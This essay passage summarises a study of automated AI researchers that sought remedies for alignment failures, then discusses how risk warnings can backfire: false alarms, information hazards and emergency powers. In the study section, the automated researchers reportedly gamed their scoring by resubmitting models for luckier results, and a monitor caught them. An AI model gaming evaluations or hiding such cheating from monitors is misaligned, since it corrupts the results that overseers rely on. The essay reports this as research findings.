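AI may also change how much a few more specialists could achieve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated researchers on ten familiar faults in AI models, including flattery, deception, made-up facts and power seeking. For each fault, five copies of an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method on a small model for about half an hour and shared their results.

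Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined several tests by geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on any one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method outperformed the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen.

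For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five automated researchers for that long cost about $130, excluding the computer time for training, while eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200.

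Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human participants couldn't test and improve their ideas. The automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all of them were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The human participants also may not have been the strongest in the field.

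In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 automated runs from human ideas and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which is more troubling for people who hope to direct the work. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

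The automated researchers needed supervision. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI trying harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

Because all ten faults already had tests, the study provides little evidence about dangers that nobody has noticed, or that appear only when a system works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, automated researchers search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Two of the paper's three authors had Anthropic affiliations, and a company selling AI researchers has an interest in showing that they work. But the proposed division of labour seems sensible on the evidence.

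Automating the search for remedies would make some specialists more valuable and others less. Suppose a researcher spends half her time finding faults and designing tests for them, and half looking for remedies. If AI takes over the second half, she can find and design tests for twice as many faults, and her work is worth up to twice as much. Someone who only looks for remedies to faults that already have tests may add almost nothing. Automation also strengthens Robin Hanson's case for waiting on some kinds of work, since people who tackle a fault that already has a test next year may have much better help from AI. For now, Anthropic still seems to want people for this work, as it was moving more than 100 of its staff into safety and security three months after the study appeared.

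## Evidence that warnings can do harm

Risk specialists may have sped up the AI race and made some bankers less careful. People who hear a warning may also stop believing later ones, learn of a weapon they had overlooked, accept dangerous emergency measures or give up hope.

### False alarms

Robin Hanson worries that early alarms about AI will teach people to ignore later ones. In his interview with AI Impacts, he compared AI to space colonisation, which enthusiasts have been calling imminent for fifty years. He thinks that when the time for it comes, people may wait too long because they have heard the claim so often. An expert who says that a pipe could break keeps her credibility if it holds, but she loses it if she said the pipe would break soon. A hundred experts can stick to the careful version, but nobody can make 100,000 fans do so. Avoiding hype has a drawback too. Hanson's example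 of a field without the fans is computer security, where experts give measured warnings and most companies ignore them because they have more pressing business.

The best data come from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

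Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, so they miss more storms and give people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in having fewer false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But his study with Sutter implies that the change should have made little difference to casualties, because shorter notice leads to about as many deaths as having fewer false alarms prevents.

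Casualties are only indirect evidence that people stopped heeding warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people how they had responded to a tornado warning in their area within the previous month. When a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the true ratio did not predict their ratings. Either people become less responsive without knowing why, or counties with many false alarms differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

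Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to respond to warnings. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87%. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to heed the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods also found little or no effect.

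False alarms might increase deaths through a change in behaviour too small to show up in a survey. Suppose 5% of people ignore even the most urgent warnings, and nearly all the deaths occur among them. If false alarms raised that share to 6%, deaths would rise by about a fifth, but the share of people taking shelter would fall only from 95% to 94%.

A resident of Carnation, a town with many false sirens, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal when a tornado is minutes away, but checking first is sensible when the danger is decades away. Tornado warnings expire within the hour, so people soon learn whether the forecasters were right, and they hear from them again the next season. A warning about this century has no such deadline, so the people who issue it can go a very long time without being proved wrong or earning trust by being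 proved right.

Pandemic flu is a closer comparison. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new strain that turned out much milder than experts had feared. Fewer than one in ten people took the vaccine, and the press mocked the health minister for overreacting. By early 2020, the state's reserve of face masks had shrunk from more than a billion to under 200 million. Embarrassment over the 2009 response probably contributed, but so did budget cuts and a 2013 decision to make employers responsible for their staff's masks.

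### Dangerous knowledge

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the harms that true information can do. A data hazard comes from specific details, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Risk specialists have most reason to worry about attention hazards, because drawing attention to dangers is their job. Bostrom argues that an attacker must search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and that if defenders talk constantly about one of them, the attacker may conclude it is the most promising.

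In one well-known case, warnings seem to have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological and chemical weapons. In an April 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that it had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001.

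The memo is unusually direct evidence, because a would-be attacker was explaining his own interest to a colleague. But al-Zawahiri was also arguing for a new project, and citing his enemies' fear helped his case. Government officials had voiced much of the concern, and a Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack had made news worldwide, so he would probably have thought of such weapons eventually. Al-Qaeda's biological programme was small, and there is no good evidence that it produced a usable weapon.

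Even a ban can draw attention to a weapon. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's germ-warfare programme in the 1930s, reportedly reasoned that biological weapons must be effective if the Geneva Protocol had prohibited them. Secrecy can also alert other countries to a weapons programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

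Researchers who study biological threats have developed some rules of thumb. They avoid publishing details that would help an attacker more than a defender, report new weaknesses privately to people who can fix them, and ask colleagues before publishing anything potentially dangerous. The last rule addresses a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers know something they should keep secret, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. If they publish only when six or more agree, it falls to about 1 in 7,000, provided their mistakes are independent. But ten people who trained together and share a funder may well make the same mistake, in which case a vote would not stop them from publishing.

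Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which left donors and other researchers little means of judging the work. Two years later, the institute said that this line of research had largely failed. Outside critics might have seen the problems earlier, though they might also have been wrong.

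Confidential review is a compromise. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams studying how bird flu might spread between mammals to leave some details out of their papers. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The review let people outside the two teams examine the arguments, but the disagreement over the second paper shows that access to the evidence alone doesn't settle such questions.

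### Dangerous remedies

Cremer and Kemp think the worst outcome of studying existential risk would be to increase it. They call this danger "response risk" and attribute it mainly to what they call the "techno-utopian approach". Its followers believe that technologically enhanced beings could have far better lives than ours, that the universe should contain as many happy lives as possible, and that securing this future can outweigh the needs of people alive now. They therefore tend to see giving up advanced technology as itself a catastrophe. If the technology is also extremely dangerous, the remaining option is to develop it and closely control everyone who might misuse it.

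Bostrom explored this option in a 2019 paper on his "vulnerable world hypothesis". He imagined that cheap weapons of mass destruction might force governments to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by "freedom officers". He had also written in 2002 that a country's decision to develop a technology capable of destroying the biosphere could justify a pre-emptive attack. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would find such arguments useful, though they don't accuse people like Bostrom of wanting tyranny.

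Cremer and Kemp give historical examples of what they call the stomp reflex, the tendency of frightened governments to seize emergency powers. Congress adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act later supported a vast system of surveillance. Emergency powers also helped to destroy the Weimar Republic. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a launch, and secrecy about the weapons weakened democratic control of the armed forces. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

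These cases are good evidence that frightened governments overreach, but much weaker evidence about risk specialists. Congress was reacting to an attack that everyone had seen. Ordinary democracy was not much of a safeguard, since Congress was elected and the Senate passed the act by 98 votes to 1. The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons goes back partly to Harry Truman's wish to keep the decision away from the generals.

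Cremer and Kemp expect the reply that scholars only explore ideas. They answer that the field seeks influence and is getting it, since a British prime minister has cited Toby Ord and a dedicated think tank passes leading scholars' advice to the British government. They also note that Bostrom published his paper in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted its ideas in a talk with more than 2.5 million views. In his defence, Bostrom made his conclusions depend on the hypothesis being true, and he acknowledged that the same measures could help a despot. The policies specialists have helped bring about so far, such as risk assessments and published safety plans, are also very mild. And many specialists don't need the techno-utopian outlook to justify their work, because the lives of people now alive are reason enough.

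The outlook could still do harm by narrowing the advice governments receive. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord for recommending research on making advanced AI safe but not recommending that its development be delayed or stopped. They reject the assumption that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, noting that a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on weather modification as a weapon.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to judge the field's proposals, and a wider range of people to do the research. They rely partly on mathematical work suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of individually abler people who think alike. They also argue that voters would not tolerate policies that put many of their own lives at risk. But American voters have rarely rewarded presidents for paying for disaster prevention, though they say they favour it.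 Cremer and Kemp also mention that many people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If it is, democratic caution also does harm. And an assembly can't properly judge a proposal whose reasons are too dangerous to publish.

### Does talk of doom breed fatalism?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that warnings can discourage the people they are meant to motivate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he complains that few writers on technological risk consider the effects of the "drumbeat of doom". He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that people should focus on themselves and their loved ones because the outlook was so grim.

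Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, checked the sources in Pinker's chapter. Pinker blames "collapse anxiety" for some of Americans' unhappiness, for example, but Torres found that the book Pinker relied on asserts this without evidence. Pinker also quotes Eric Zencey on the seductions of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey told Torres that people kept taking the line out of context and he did believe in the ecological danger. Torres adds that fear can motivate people, but supports this mainly with personal experience, which is no better evidence than Pinker's.

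Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, reported that about half of all respondents agreed with the grim statement, but nearly 80% agreed that people must transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Many must have agreed with both. The survey can't show whether warnings made anyone gloomy. Melanie Tannenbaum led a 2015 meta-analysis of experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health. It found that the messages usually changed people's attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. They worked better when they told people what they could do, which is easier for smoking than for an engineered pandemic.

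Pinker's other main example is the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble. This is a fair comparison, although some of them probably used software that others had repaired. Torres replies that the news report Pinker cites found legitimate concerns among the exaggerations. The report also credited the preparations with helping financial markets reopen quickly after 11 September 2001.

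### Making harm less likely

Stating a probability helps to protect a specialist's credibility, as long as listeners remember it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a specialist is well calibrated, meaning that her 5% dangers occur 5% of the time, and a 50% chance that the dangers she describes never happen. After one 5% danger fails to occur, the listener should still give her a 49% chance of being well calibrated, and after twenty, 26%. If she had given the first danger a 90% chance, its failure to occur would have reduced the listener's estimate to 9%. Calling a disaster unlikely also reduced the blame for false alarms in Caviola and colleagues' experiments. Saying what can be done about a danger should make fatalism less likely.

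More varied funding would make it easier to disagree. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. They have said that some senior colleagues privately feared that criticising leading figures would lose them money from such funders. That is one side's account, but a researcher who depends on a single funder has reason to be careful.

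However, having more independent groups means more people might publish something dangerous. If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish the same dangerous finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty. Funders could support rival groups but require all of them to submit sensitive work to the same confidential reviewers. Some of those reviewers should come from outside the field and not depend on its funding.
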